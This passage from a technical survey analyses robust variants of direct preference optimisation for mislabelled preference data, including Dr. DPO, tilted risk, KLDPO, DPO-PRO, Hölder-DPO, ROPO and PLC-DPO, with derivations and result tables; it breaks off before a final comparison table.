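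Tuning may explain why Wang and colleagues found large gains on HH and TL;DR while Cho and colleagues found almost none. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.01, a tenth of the value in the 2024 tests on HH. At that β, a margin of 0.2 requires the odds between two responses to change by a factor of $e^{20}$. If most margins stay between −0.2 and 0.2, the weights at β′ = 1 stay between about 0.9 and 1.1, and Dr. DPO behaves almost exactly like DPO. Cho and colleagues also accumulated gradients over smaller batches, which could have evened out the weights further. Developers can record the weights during training and lower β′ if nearly all of them are close to one.

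## Does a robust objective trust surprising pairs less or more?

Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy fits badly, while other methods also described as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) give them more. Either choice can be right, because a badly fitted pair may be a labelling error or a correct example that the policy has not learned yet.

### Errors before training and changes after it

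Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate two aims by when the trouble happens. DRO prepares for a change after training, when users may differ from the people who supplied the data. The learner picks the parameters θ first, and an imagined adversary then picks the worst distribution $Q$ near the data:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

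Classical robust statistics deals with errors that entered the sample before anyone analysed it. The damage is already done, so the learner looks for a plausible clean dataset near the recorded one:

$$\min_\theta\; \min_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\theta].$$

Blanchet and colleagues call the first approach pessimistic and the second optimistic. The pessimistic approach increases the weight of high-loss examples, while the optimistic approach reduces it.

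Estimating a typical value from the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 shows the difference. Minimising the squared errors with equal weights gives the mean, 22. An adversary who can put all the weight on the worst-fitted number moves the estimate to 50.5, halfway between the extremes. An optimist picks the weights that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. If the reciprocals of the $n$ weights must add up to $n^2$, the smallest possible sum is $(\sum_i |\theta - \xi_i|)^2/n^2$, where $\xi_i$ are the numbers and $\theta$ is the estimate. Setting $\theta$ to the median, 3, minimises this expression.

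This derivation of the median comes from *Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2021), which gives the optimistic approach that name. The paper also combines the approach with DRO, using the optimistic part to handle outliers and the pessimistic part to prepare for new data.

*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna, 2024) objects that a best-case formulation is the opposite of a robust one in the usual sense. The best-case formulation is justified by its resemblance to estimators that already work, such as the median, not by an argument from first principles. The paper traces the conflict to what each field assumes about the true distribution. DRO usually assumes nothing about it, so it can't tell an outlier from a rare but genuine example. Discarding outliers makes sense only if the true distribution seldom produces such examples.

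Dr. DPO depends on the policy seldom being wrong when it strongly disagrees with a preference label. This assumption is least plausible early in training and on rare kinds of prompt.

The optimistic and pessimistic approaches also reduce different kinds of error. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (Okuno, 2024) lets each recorded outcome shift by a small amount. Choosing these shifts optimistically gives the Huber loss, which resists outliers because it grows only linearly for large errors. Shifting the inputs instead, and choosing those shifts pessimistically, works roughly like penalising the model's parameters. In the paper's simulations, optimism reduced bias and pessimism reduced variance.

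### The sign in Dr. DPO

Wu and colleagues define DRO in the usual way, as maximising the loss over distributions. But for Dr. DPO they maximise the average of $h$, the log-probability of the recorded choice. The DPO loss is $\ell = -h$, so

$$\max_w \mathbb{E}[w h] = -\min_w \mathbb{E}[w \ell].$$

Training then raises this quantity, so it minimises the loss over both the parameters and the weights. Dr. DPO is therefore optimistic. In Wu and colleagues' two-pair example, the weights they describe as the worst case raise the total of $h$ from −1.1 to −0.2.

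The method can still resist flipped labels, as the median resists outliers. But it doesn't inherit DRO's protection against changes after training.

Both signs belong to one family of losses. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss over $N$ examples with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{t \ell_i}\Big).$$

The tilt $t$ sets how much surprising examples count. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain average of the losses. At large positive values it approaches the largest loss, and at large negative values the smallest. Setting $t = -1/\beta'$ gives the Dr. DPO loss. The default β′ = 1 corresponds to a tilt of −1, and β′ = 2, which Wu and colleagues call risk-tolerant, to a tilt of −0.5. Even that setting gives surprising pairs less weight than DPO does, because DPO's tilt is zero. If exploitation means fitting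 the recorded labels closely, a positive tilt does more than any value of β′ to exploit labels that contradict the policy.

Li and colleagues used a tilt of −2, equivalent to β′ = 0.5, in all their tests with noisy data. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, it raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8% with 40% noise and from 28.4% to 45.5% with 80%. Training on only the clean images gave 82.0% and 79.2%. The comparison with preference data is loose because random errors in a ten-class task are spread over many wrong answers. A preference pair has only one, so at an 80% flip rate most labels would be that answer.

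Negative tilts also have better theoretical support than the flawed bound for Dr. DPO. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gap between the tilted training loss and the true average loss, even when individual losses can be arbitrarily large. If the losses have finite variance, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. The paper also proves guarantees for training data with noisy outliers.

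The tilt has no effect when each update uses only one example, as the previous section showed for Dr. DPO. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) proposes a modified loss that preserves the tilt's effect in that case.

### The two-pair example with the sign reversed

In Wu and colleagues' example, the correctly labelled pair has a loss of 0.1 and the flipped pair has a loss of 1.0. Reversing the sign makes each weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where τ takes the place of β′. The table shows the flipped pair's weight and how many times larger its gradient coefficient is than the correct pair's once DPO's own factor σ(−m) is included.

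| β′ or τ | Flipped pair's weight, Dr. DPO | Relative push, Dr. DPO | Flipped pair's weight, sign reversed | Relative push, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.0008 | 2.00 | 54,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 1.72 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 2.7 | 1.42 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.2 | 1.22 | 10 |
| Infinite (DPO) | 1 | 6.6 | 1 | 6.6 |

If the second label is an error, the reversed sign makes DPO's existing problem much worse. But the calculation uses only the losses, so the numbers would be the same if the label were correct and the policy had misjudged an unusual prompt. In that case, Dr. DPO would give less weight to the more useful of the two pairs.

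### Worst-case versions of DPO

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that proposed FA-DPO, use the pessimistic sign in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. They address the case where a model is trained on one population's preferences and used by another. The adversary may pick any distribution of prompts, responses and labels within a distance ρ of the training distribution. The two versions of the method measure that distance differently.

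Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The adversary can therefore introduce pairs that resemble the recorded ones without matching them. Finding the exact worst case is impractical for a language model, so WDPO approximates it by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \rho_0 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z \ell(z)\|^2}.$$

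Here $z$ is a training example in numerical form, and $\rho_0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when small changes to the examples would change the loss a lot. The gradient contains DPO's factor σ(−m), so badly fitted pairs contribute most, other things being equal.

Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO) only lets the adversary reweight the recorded pairs. The approximate worst-case weights are

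$$w_i \propto e^{(\ell_i - \bar\ell)/\tau},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss. It cancels when the weights are rescaled, which leaves the reversed weights from the two-pair example. A smaller τ concentrates training on fewer pairs.

For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for DPO. They leave open whether a better proof could close the gap.

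They first trained GPT-2 on preferences that mixed two rewards, one for text expressing anger and one for fear, weighted mostly towards fear. They then evaluated it on mixtures that gave anger more weight. DPO did best near the training mixture but got much worse further from it, while both robust versions stayed stable. In a second experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored it on five measures. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five, including measures not used in training.

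In the third experiment, a model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and the worst to form a pair. Xu and colleagues then tested the trained models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks. The table shows the three benchmarks with the largest changes.

| Model | Method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
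| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| | WDPO, ρ₀ = 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| | WDPO, ρ₀ = 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO's gains in instruction following are large, but its reasoning score fell by 0.08 on the largest model. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics than the 3-billion one. DPO may have damaged the larger model. If so, part of KLDPO's gain on that model comes from doing less damage.

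None of the three experiments flipped labels, and the third had unusually clean ones, because the same reward model rarely scores a best-of-ten response below a worst-of-ten one. Clean labels matter here because the values of τ were extreme. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 485 million times the weight. With labels this clean, the extra weight goes to pairs that the policy really has misranked, but if some labels were flipped, a single error could dominate an update.

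### When hard pairs are mostly errors

Whether extra weight on surprising pairs helps depends on how accurate the policy already is. If it ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly and a share ε of labels flips independently of its mistakes, the share of its disagreements that are flipped labels is

$$\frac{a\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon + (1-a)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With 20% of labels flipped, the share of surprising pairs that are mislabelled rises from 32% for the 65% accurate policy in the previous section's example to 83% for a 95% accurate policy. Worst-case weights therefore help most early in training and become more harmful as the policy improves. Dr. DPO's weights, by contrast, are least reliable early in training.

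Repeated judgements behave differently from single ones. If a share $q$ of many labels favours a response, minimising the tilted loss with $t = 1/\tau$ gives the margin

$$m^* = \frac{\tau}{\tau+1}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A worst-case method therefore shrinks DPO's margin, whereas Dr. DPO with β′ above 1 widens it. If the true gap is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped, DPO learns a gap of 0.57, while the worst-case loss gives 0.28 at τ = 1 and 0.05 at τ = 0.1. The ranking stays correct, but the policy learns little from labels that mostly agree. Worst-case training can also memorise isolated errors, because a flipped pair with no similar pairs to contradict it keeps gaining weight until the policy has fitted it.

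### DPO-PRO limits the adversary to the labels

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue that an adversary that controls the whole dataset makes training too cautious, because it can put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur. Their method, DPO with preference robustness (DPO-PRO), keeps the prompts and responses fixed and gives every pair the same weight. The adversary can change only the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other.

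The method needs a soft label $q$, an estimate of that probability, for each pair. An AI judge can supply one through repeated verdicts or a numerical score, and so can a vote among several annotators. The adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

This is a limit on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The worst $p$ is at the end of the allowed range that contradicts the policy. If the policy favours the first response, the worst case is $q - \sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$, or zero if that is negative. It can be calculated exactly, with negligible extra computation.

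Kim and colleagues show that this amounts to DPO with a penalty on confidence. The losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly the margin $m$, so while $p$ stays between 0 and 1 the loss for a pair simplifies to

$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m) + \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

A penalty on an absolute value can hold the margin at exactly zero. Here it does so when $q$ is within $\tfrac12\sqrt{\rho/(1+\rho)}$ of one half, so the policy learns no preference from pairs whose soft labels are this close to one half. The table shows the best margin for other cases.

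| Soft label $q$ | DPO | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 1.02 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A flipped pair can't dominate training as it can under KLDPO. But the last row shows that an ordinary yes-or-no label gets no protection, because $q(1-q)$ is zero and the loss is exactly DPO's. The same is true of labels from an AI judge that is consistently and confidently wrong, for example because it always favours the longer answer.

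For yes-or-no labels, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the target of 1 with 1 − ε, as cDPO does. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the target probability for the recorded choice falls from 0.90 to 0.81 when the policy agrees with the label. When the policy disagrees, the worst case raises the target to 0.995. At a margin of −2.2, the pair's gradient weight is then 0.895, compared with 0.80 under cDPO and 0.90 under DPO. If the label is flipped, the worst-case step therefore removes nearly all the benefit of smoothing.

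### What the DPO-PRO experiments measured

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. A reward model supplied the clean soft labels $q^*$. To simulate a flip probability α, they mixed each label with its reverse:

$$q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,q^* + \alpha\,(1-q^*).$$

At α = 0.3, every soft label lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and still favours the right response. At α = 0.6, every label lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and favours the wrong one. The soft labels therefore represent noise by weakening or reversing every preference, whereas in a real dataset only some labels are wrong.

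| Method | Mean reward at α = 0, 0.3 and 0.6 | Win rate at α = 0, 0.3 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877, 729, 400 | 43.8%, 36.2%, 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 898, 754, 419 | 44.9%, 38.8%, 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 924, 713, 447 | 43.2%, 35.2%, 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 913, 695, 500 | 41.7%, 33.3%, 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 781, 656, 499 | 40.3%, 33.5%, 28.0% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to the dataset's chosen one. At α = 0.3, the only realistic noise level here, Dr. DPO did best and every version of DPO-PRO did worse than plain DPO. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO had the best reward-based results at all noise levels, but their table contradicts this. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, a later paper on the method, acknowledges the weaker results at 0.3.

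The zero-margin rule explains much of this pattern. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO ignores soft labels between 0.35 and 0.65. At α = 0.6, every pair falls in that range, so the reference model minimises the loss. With ρ = 0.03, only pairs with a very clear original preference fall outside the ignored range. The two settings finished with almost identical rewards, as expected if neither policy had moved far from the reference model. DPO-PRO's advantage at α = 0.6 therefore probably comes from not learning from the labels, which were all reversed.

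At α = 0.3, the same rule discards useful information. The mixing has already pulled the soft labels towards one half, so with ρ = 0.1 the policy ignores any pair whose clean preference was weaker than about 88%. cDPO discounts noisy labels twice in much the same way. Dr. DPO was limited by its batch size of two, which let it compare each pair with only one other.

The method is intended for a maternal health programme run by the nonprofit ARMMAN. A language model turns an instruction, such as giving priority to older mothers, into a reward function for deciding who gets a health worker's call. In the simulation, 210 of 2,100 mothers get a call each week. GPT-4o-mini compared each pair of candidate functions ten times to produce the soft labels.

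*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* reports that Phi-3-mini scored higher with DPO-PRO than with DPO or Dr. DPO on reward functions designed by people. When noise was added to the labels at α = 0.3, DPO-PRO's score (with ρ = 0.3) rose from 5,797 to 5,905, and DPO's rose from 5,465 to 5,707. With Llama-3-8B, Kim and colleagues found that the same noise raised DPO-PRO's win rate from 35.3% to 63.9% and lowered DPO's from 55.0% to 45.0%. The later paper suggests that noise may discourage overfitting to labels that were already unreliable. A rise of nearly 29 points after the labels got worse is still weak evidence of robustness, as was Dr. DPO's rise on HH.

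### Combining the two aims

A dataset can contain flipped labels and also underrepresent some of the people who will use the model. Li and colleagues handle both problems with two tilts, a negative one within each group of examples and a positive one across groups. For preference data, a group could be a type of prompt or a population of annotators.

Suppose two groups of ten pairs each contain one pair with a flipped label. The policy fits the correct pairs well in the first group, with a loss of 0.1, and poorly in the second, with a loss of 1.0. Both flipped pairs have a loss of 3.0. The table gives each pair's weight relative to a correct pair in the first group, for tilts of 1 and −1.

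| Pair | Negative tilt only | Positive tilt only | Negative within groups, positive across them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First group, flipped | 0.06 | 18 | 0.06 |
| Second group, correct | 0.41 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Second group, flipped | 0.06 | 18 | 0.33 |

A single negative tilt suppresses the neglected group along with the errors, while a single positive tilt gives the errors the most weight. Using both tilts gives more weight to the neglected group's correct pairs and keeps the weight of both flipped pairs low. Li and colleagues found that this method did much better than existing ones on classification tasks with both noisy labels and unequal class sizes. But it requires knowing the groups, and if most labels in a group are wrong, the positive tilt will amplify those errors.

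Distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), which Runtian Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't need groups. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) recounts that they found ordinary DRO became unstable and performed poorly on data with outliers. DORO therefore drops the worst-fitted examples at each update and applies the worst-case weights to the rest.

On preference pairs, DORO would remove the errors that KLDPO amplifies most, but only if the pairs the policy disagrees with most are mostly errors. If they aren't, as may happen early in training, DORO would mostly discard pairs that the policy should learn from. The developer must also decide what share of pairs to drop, and the right share depends on the flip rate, which is unknown.

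## Can wrong labels be detected and ignored?

DORO must be given the share of pairs to drop. Other methods use the margins of the policy being trained to identify suspicious labels, then give them almost no influence, remove them or reverse them. One of these methods also estimates how many labels are wrong.

Fujisawa and colleagues apply a strict standard from classical robust statistics, under which a label that is wrong enough should have no effect on the result. In the earlier example of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, changing 100 to 1,000 raises the mean from 22 to 202. The median stays at 3, but the outlier still affects it, because the median of the other four numbers is 2.5. An estimator that met the standard would return to about 2.5 as the outlier moved further from the other numbers. Statisticians call this property redescending, because the outlier's influence rises with distance at first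 and then falls back to zero.

The influence function makes this precise. Let θ*(ε) be the best parameters when a share ε of the training pairs are flipped. The average gradient is zero there:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\nabla\ell] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flip}}[\nabla\ell] = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives the influence of the flipped pairs:

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{flip}}[\nabla\ell].$$

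The matrix $H$ contains the average second derivatives of the loss on clean pairs, so it doesn't depend on the flipped pairs. The influence of the flipped pairs is therefore proportional to the gradient they produce in a policy trained on clean data. For losses like DPO, that gradient is a weight times the bracketed term, which raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. If the bracketed term stays bounded, a loss is redescending when the weight falls to zero as the margin goes to minus infinity.

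### Hölder-DPO's loss

DPO's weight approaches one in that limit. Fujisawa and colleagues trace this to the KL divergence, which DPO implicitly minimises between the data and the policy's preferences, and which is very sensitive to outliers. Their method, Hölder-DPO, replaces it with a member of the Hölder family of divergences called the density power divergence. Up to a constant, the new objective is

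$$-(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\big] + \gamma \int \sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}\,ds,$$

where the integral runs over all possible pairs $s$. Only the first term depends on the recorded labels, and its gradient gives each pair the weight

$$\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\sigma(-m).$$

The second factor comes from DPO. The first goes to zero when the recorded choice is very unlikely under the policy, so the loss is redescending for any γ above zero. A larger γ makes the weight fall sooner.

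The integral is intractable for a language model, so the code averages $\sigma(m)^{1+\gamma}$ over the recorded pairs, an approximation that Fujisawa and colleagues call coarse. This changes the weight to $\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\sigma(-m)^2$, which still falls to zero. But at their default of γ = 2, the weight is the same at a margin of 2.2 as at −2.2. If many labels bear on one judgement, even a slight majority then pushes the optimal margin to infinity, as with Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. Summing over the two possible labels of each pair would have been exact and kept the optimum at the true preference probability.

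The table compares how strongly a pair influences the policy under each loss as the pair's margin becomes more negative. Each figure is relative to the pair's influence under the same loss at a margin of zero.

| Loss | Margin −2.2 | Margin −5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.80 | 1.99 | 2 |
| cDPO (ε = 0.1) | 2.00 | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| rDPO (ε = 0.1) | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.8 |
| IPO | 5.4 | 11 | no limit |
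| FA-DPO (flip rate 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Dr. DPO (β′ = 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO in theory (γ = 2) | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Hölder-DPO as coded (γ = 2) | 0.13 | 0.0007 | 0 |

### Dr. DPO is redescending too

The table contradicts Fujisawa and colleagues, who state that no earlier method is redescending and offer a proof that Dr. DPO is not. Their proof depends on how one normalises its weights.

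In Dr. DPO, a pair's weight is $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$ divided by the average of that quantity over all pairs. As a flipped pair's margin goes to minus infinity, the numerator goes to zero, but the clean pairs keep the average above zero, so the weight goes to zero. A shorter argument starts from the loss, which is −β′ times the logarithm of the average of $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. Taking a logarithm doesn't change where the maximum is, so Dr. DPO has the same optimum as the plain average, which is the first term of Hölder-DPO with γ = 1/β′.

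Their theorem on Dr. DPO instead divides by the average over the flipped pairs alone, although its proof begins with a gradient normalised over the whole contaminated dataset. With one flipped pair, the numerator and denominator are identical, so the weight is one at every margin. With several, some weights may vanish, but their average is still one. The limit is therefore the same as DPO's, and their conclusion follows.

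In a batch with one flipped pair at a margin of −5 and three correct pairs at 2.2, with β′ = 1, the flipped pair's weight is 0.01 if the average covers the whole batch and 1 if it covers only flipped pairs. Averaging over only flipped pairs would describe Dr. DPO only if every pair in the batch were flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, that happens in 2.6% of batches of four. It also happens in 40% of batches of one, but at that batch size Dr. DPO is the same as DPO.

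So for the loss that Wu and colleagues defined, Dr. DPO is redescending at any finite β′, and Hölder-DPO's better results must have another cause. The property is also limited to a vanishingly small share of flipped labels, and only those to which a well-trained policy assigns almost no probability. A flipped label on a nearly tied pair, with a margin of −0.5, still has almost its full influence.

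### Estimating the flip rate

Fujisawa and colleagues add an estimate of the share of wrong labels that requires no clean data. If the loss ignores flipped pairs, the policy matches only the clean part of the data, which makes up 1 − ε of the total. They multiply the policy's probabilities by a free scale factor and solve for its best value, which should be close to 1 − ε. The version in their code gives

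$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \bar\sigma\;\frac{\sum_i \sigma(m_i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_i \sigma(m_i)^{1+\gamma}},$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average of σ(m). They added $\bar\sigma$ because the ratio alone is never below one, so it would always imply that no labels were wrong. If the policy gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label 0, the ratio is one and the estimate is exact. The method then sorts the pairs by σ(m) and flags the lowest share $\hat\varepsilon$ as errors.

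This relies on the assumption, called tail contamination in the paper, that a policy trained on clean data would assign the flipped labels very low probability. The assumption is reasonable when one response is clearly better. A flipped label has a probability of 5% when the true reward gap is 3, but 27% when the gap is 1.

The formula also treats close calls as errors. Suppose every pair has a true gap of 1 and the policy has learnt this exactly. With γ = 2, the estimate is 14% when no labels are flipped, 19% when 20% are flipped and 24% when 40% are flipped. If training instead makes the policy certain of the response that most labels favour, the estimate equals the share of labels in the minority, which is 27% without any flips.

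### Finding injected errors

Fujisawa and colleagues flipped labels at random in their controlled tests. The first test followed Chowdhury and colleagues' set-up with IMDB reviews and again used only pairs with clearly different rewards, which makes tail contamination plausible. Hölder-DPO achieved the highest average reward at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% but fell short at higher rates.

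They also varied γ with 40% of labels flipped. The last three columns below are calculated from their estimates and the share of flagged pairs that really were flipped.

| γ | Mean reward | Estimated flip rate | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flips found | Correct labels flagged | Flip rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 15% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 3% | 24% |
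| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 6% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 11% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 16% | 10% |

The default of γ = 2 flags few correct labels but misses nearly half of the flips. The best setting, γ = 6, gives the estimate closest to the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know. A large γ also makes it easier for a policy to get stuck. With the loss as coded and γ = 6, a policy that favours a response by a margin of more than 0.35 will keep moving towards it even if 80% of the labels oppose it.

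The second test used Golden HH, a version of HH in which GPT-4's answers replace the low-quality responses. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates with two small models and detected flipped labels almost perfectly. Detection is easy on this dataset because a policy can recognise many flips from the contrast between GPT-4's writing and an older model's. Hölder-DPO also had higher win rates than Dr. DPO and DPO on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, with 40% of labels flipped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it won 63.1% of comparisons, against 60.6% for Dr. DPO and 58.0% for DPO. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 64.7%, 62.0% and 60.2% respectively.

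### Removing suspected errors from HH

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied the method to the original HH data, with no added flips, and got an estimate of about 25%. This is not strong evidence of flipped labels, because the formula also counts close calls, which were common on HH in Gao and colleagues' simulation.

Removing the flagged pairs and retraining raised every method's win rate, as judged by a GPT-4 model. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the remaining pairs beat Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. Hölder-DPO was thus more useful here for cleaning the data than as a training loss.

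But the pairs removed may not have been mislabelled. The two examples in the appendix are requests for help with taking cocaine and hiding a camera among someone's belongings. In each, both responses comply to some degree, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count these as flips because the more informative response is more helpful. Yet crowd workers for the harmless part of HH had to identify the more harmful response, and by that standard the labels are right. A policy that has learnt to be helpful from the rest of the data will assign these labels a low probability.

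Removing such pairs can still improve the model. In both examples the chosen response is harmful, and DPO would have made it more likely relative to the rejected one. The gain may therefore come from removing pointwise noise rather than wrong rankings. Retraining without a random quarter of the pairs and checking a sample of the flagged ones by hand would help distinguish these explanations. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats the majority's view as the truth and minority views as noise, which they consider unsuitable for matters of opinion.

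### ROPO removes pairs and writes replacements

Robust preference optimization (ROPO), from Liang and colleagues, builds the removal into training. It alternates between training the policy and discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. This is the optimistic approach from the previous section, with weights of 0 or 1. The loss combines DPO's with a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

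The average of σ(−m) over a whole dataset is one minus the average probability that the policy gives to the recorded choices, so it has the same optimum as Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. Random flips multiply its average gradient by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, so Liang and colleagues call it noise-tolerant. At their setting of α = 14, a pair's weight peaks at a margin near zero and falls to a quarter of that peak as the margin goes to minus infinity. The DPO term keeps the weight from reaching zero, so ROPO is not redescending.

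Liang and colleagues also argue that DPO's loss can't separate flipped pairs from correct ones before training has converged. With 30% of labels flipped and true preferences of 60%, their theorem requires the policy's probabilities to be within four percentage points of DPO's optimum, but only within 50 points of the new term's optimum. The latter optimum is a probability of 0 or 1, so being within 50 points of it means ranking the pair correctly. A policy that correctly ranks both a flipped pair and a correctly labelled one will also have a higher DPO loss on the flipped pair. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so for a given policy they put the pairs in the same order, and the new term helps by training a policy that orders them better.

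Discarding a pair also discards its prompt, so ROPO samples several new responses to that prompt from the policy. Without any labelling, it pairs each original response with a new one, treats the original as preferred, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, adding the components one at a time. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

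| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

The ROPO paper concludes that filtering is the most effective component, but at a 40% flip rate the loss accounts for 3.7 points of the gain and filtering for 1.7. The full ROPO method had a much larger advantage on TL;DR. With Llama-2-7B, its win rate against the dataset's chosen summaries stayed between 78% and 79% at all three flip rates, while DPO's fell from 57% to 35%. ROPO already led by 22 points with no added flips, so much of its lead may be unrelated to the added flips.

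### PLC-DPO reverses labels

A flipped pair still contains information, because reversing its label gives a correct one. Posterior label correction DPO (PLC-DPO), which Cho and colleagues published in 2026, is designed to recover that information. It treats each label as clean, flipped or tied, where "tied" means the pair gives no good reason to prefer either response.

It first converts the margin into a standard score $z$, by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their standard deviation. Each state then gets a score:

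$$\text{clean: } \frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{flipped: } -\frac{z}{\tau_1}, \qquad \text{tied: } -\frac{|z|}{\tau_2}.$$

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly the scores respond to the margin. The method adds a fixed starting preference for each state to the scores, then converts them into weights with a softmax. It uses these weights to mix three losses: −log σ(m) for a clean label, −log σ(−m) for a flipped one, and log(1 + e^{|m|}) for a tie. The tie loss pulls the margin towards zero. Training uses plain DPO for the first 7% of steps and then phases in the correction, more strongly for pairs with one dominant state.

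Because PLC-DPO uses the standard score of each margin, it can treat a close call as a wrong label just because the policy has larger margins on other pairs. Suppose recent margins average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A pair with a margin of 0.2 then has a $z$ of −1. If the three states start with equal weight, Cho and colleagues' main settings give "flipped" 91% of the weight, and the update pushes against the label even though the policy's positive margin matches it.

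Reversal is nevertheless the most useful part of the method. In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with DPO across four benchmarks. It won 51.6% without the flipped state and 57.6% without the tied state. Without the warm-up and the confidence rule it won 48.9%, which suggests that letting an unreliable policy correct labels early on substantially reduces performance.

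### The comparison over 57 settings

Cho and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of robust methods on preference data. The comparison includes methods already described, as well as RE-PO, which weights the recorded and reversed orders by their estimated probabilities, and γ-PO, which sets a separate target margin for each pair. The table gives mean win rates against DPO trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement over DPO. A setting is a combination of training data, model and benchmark.

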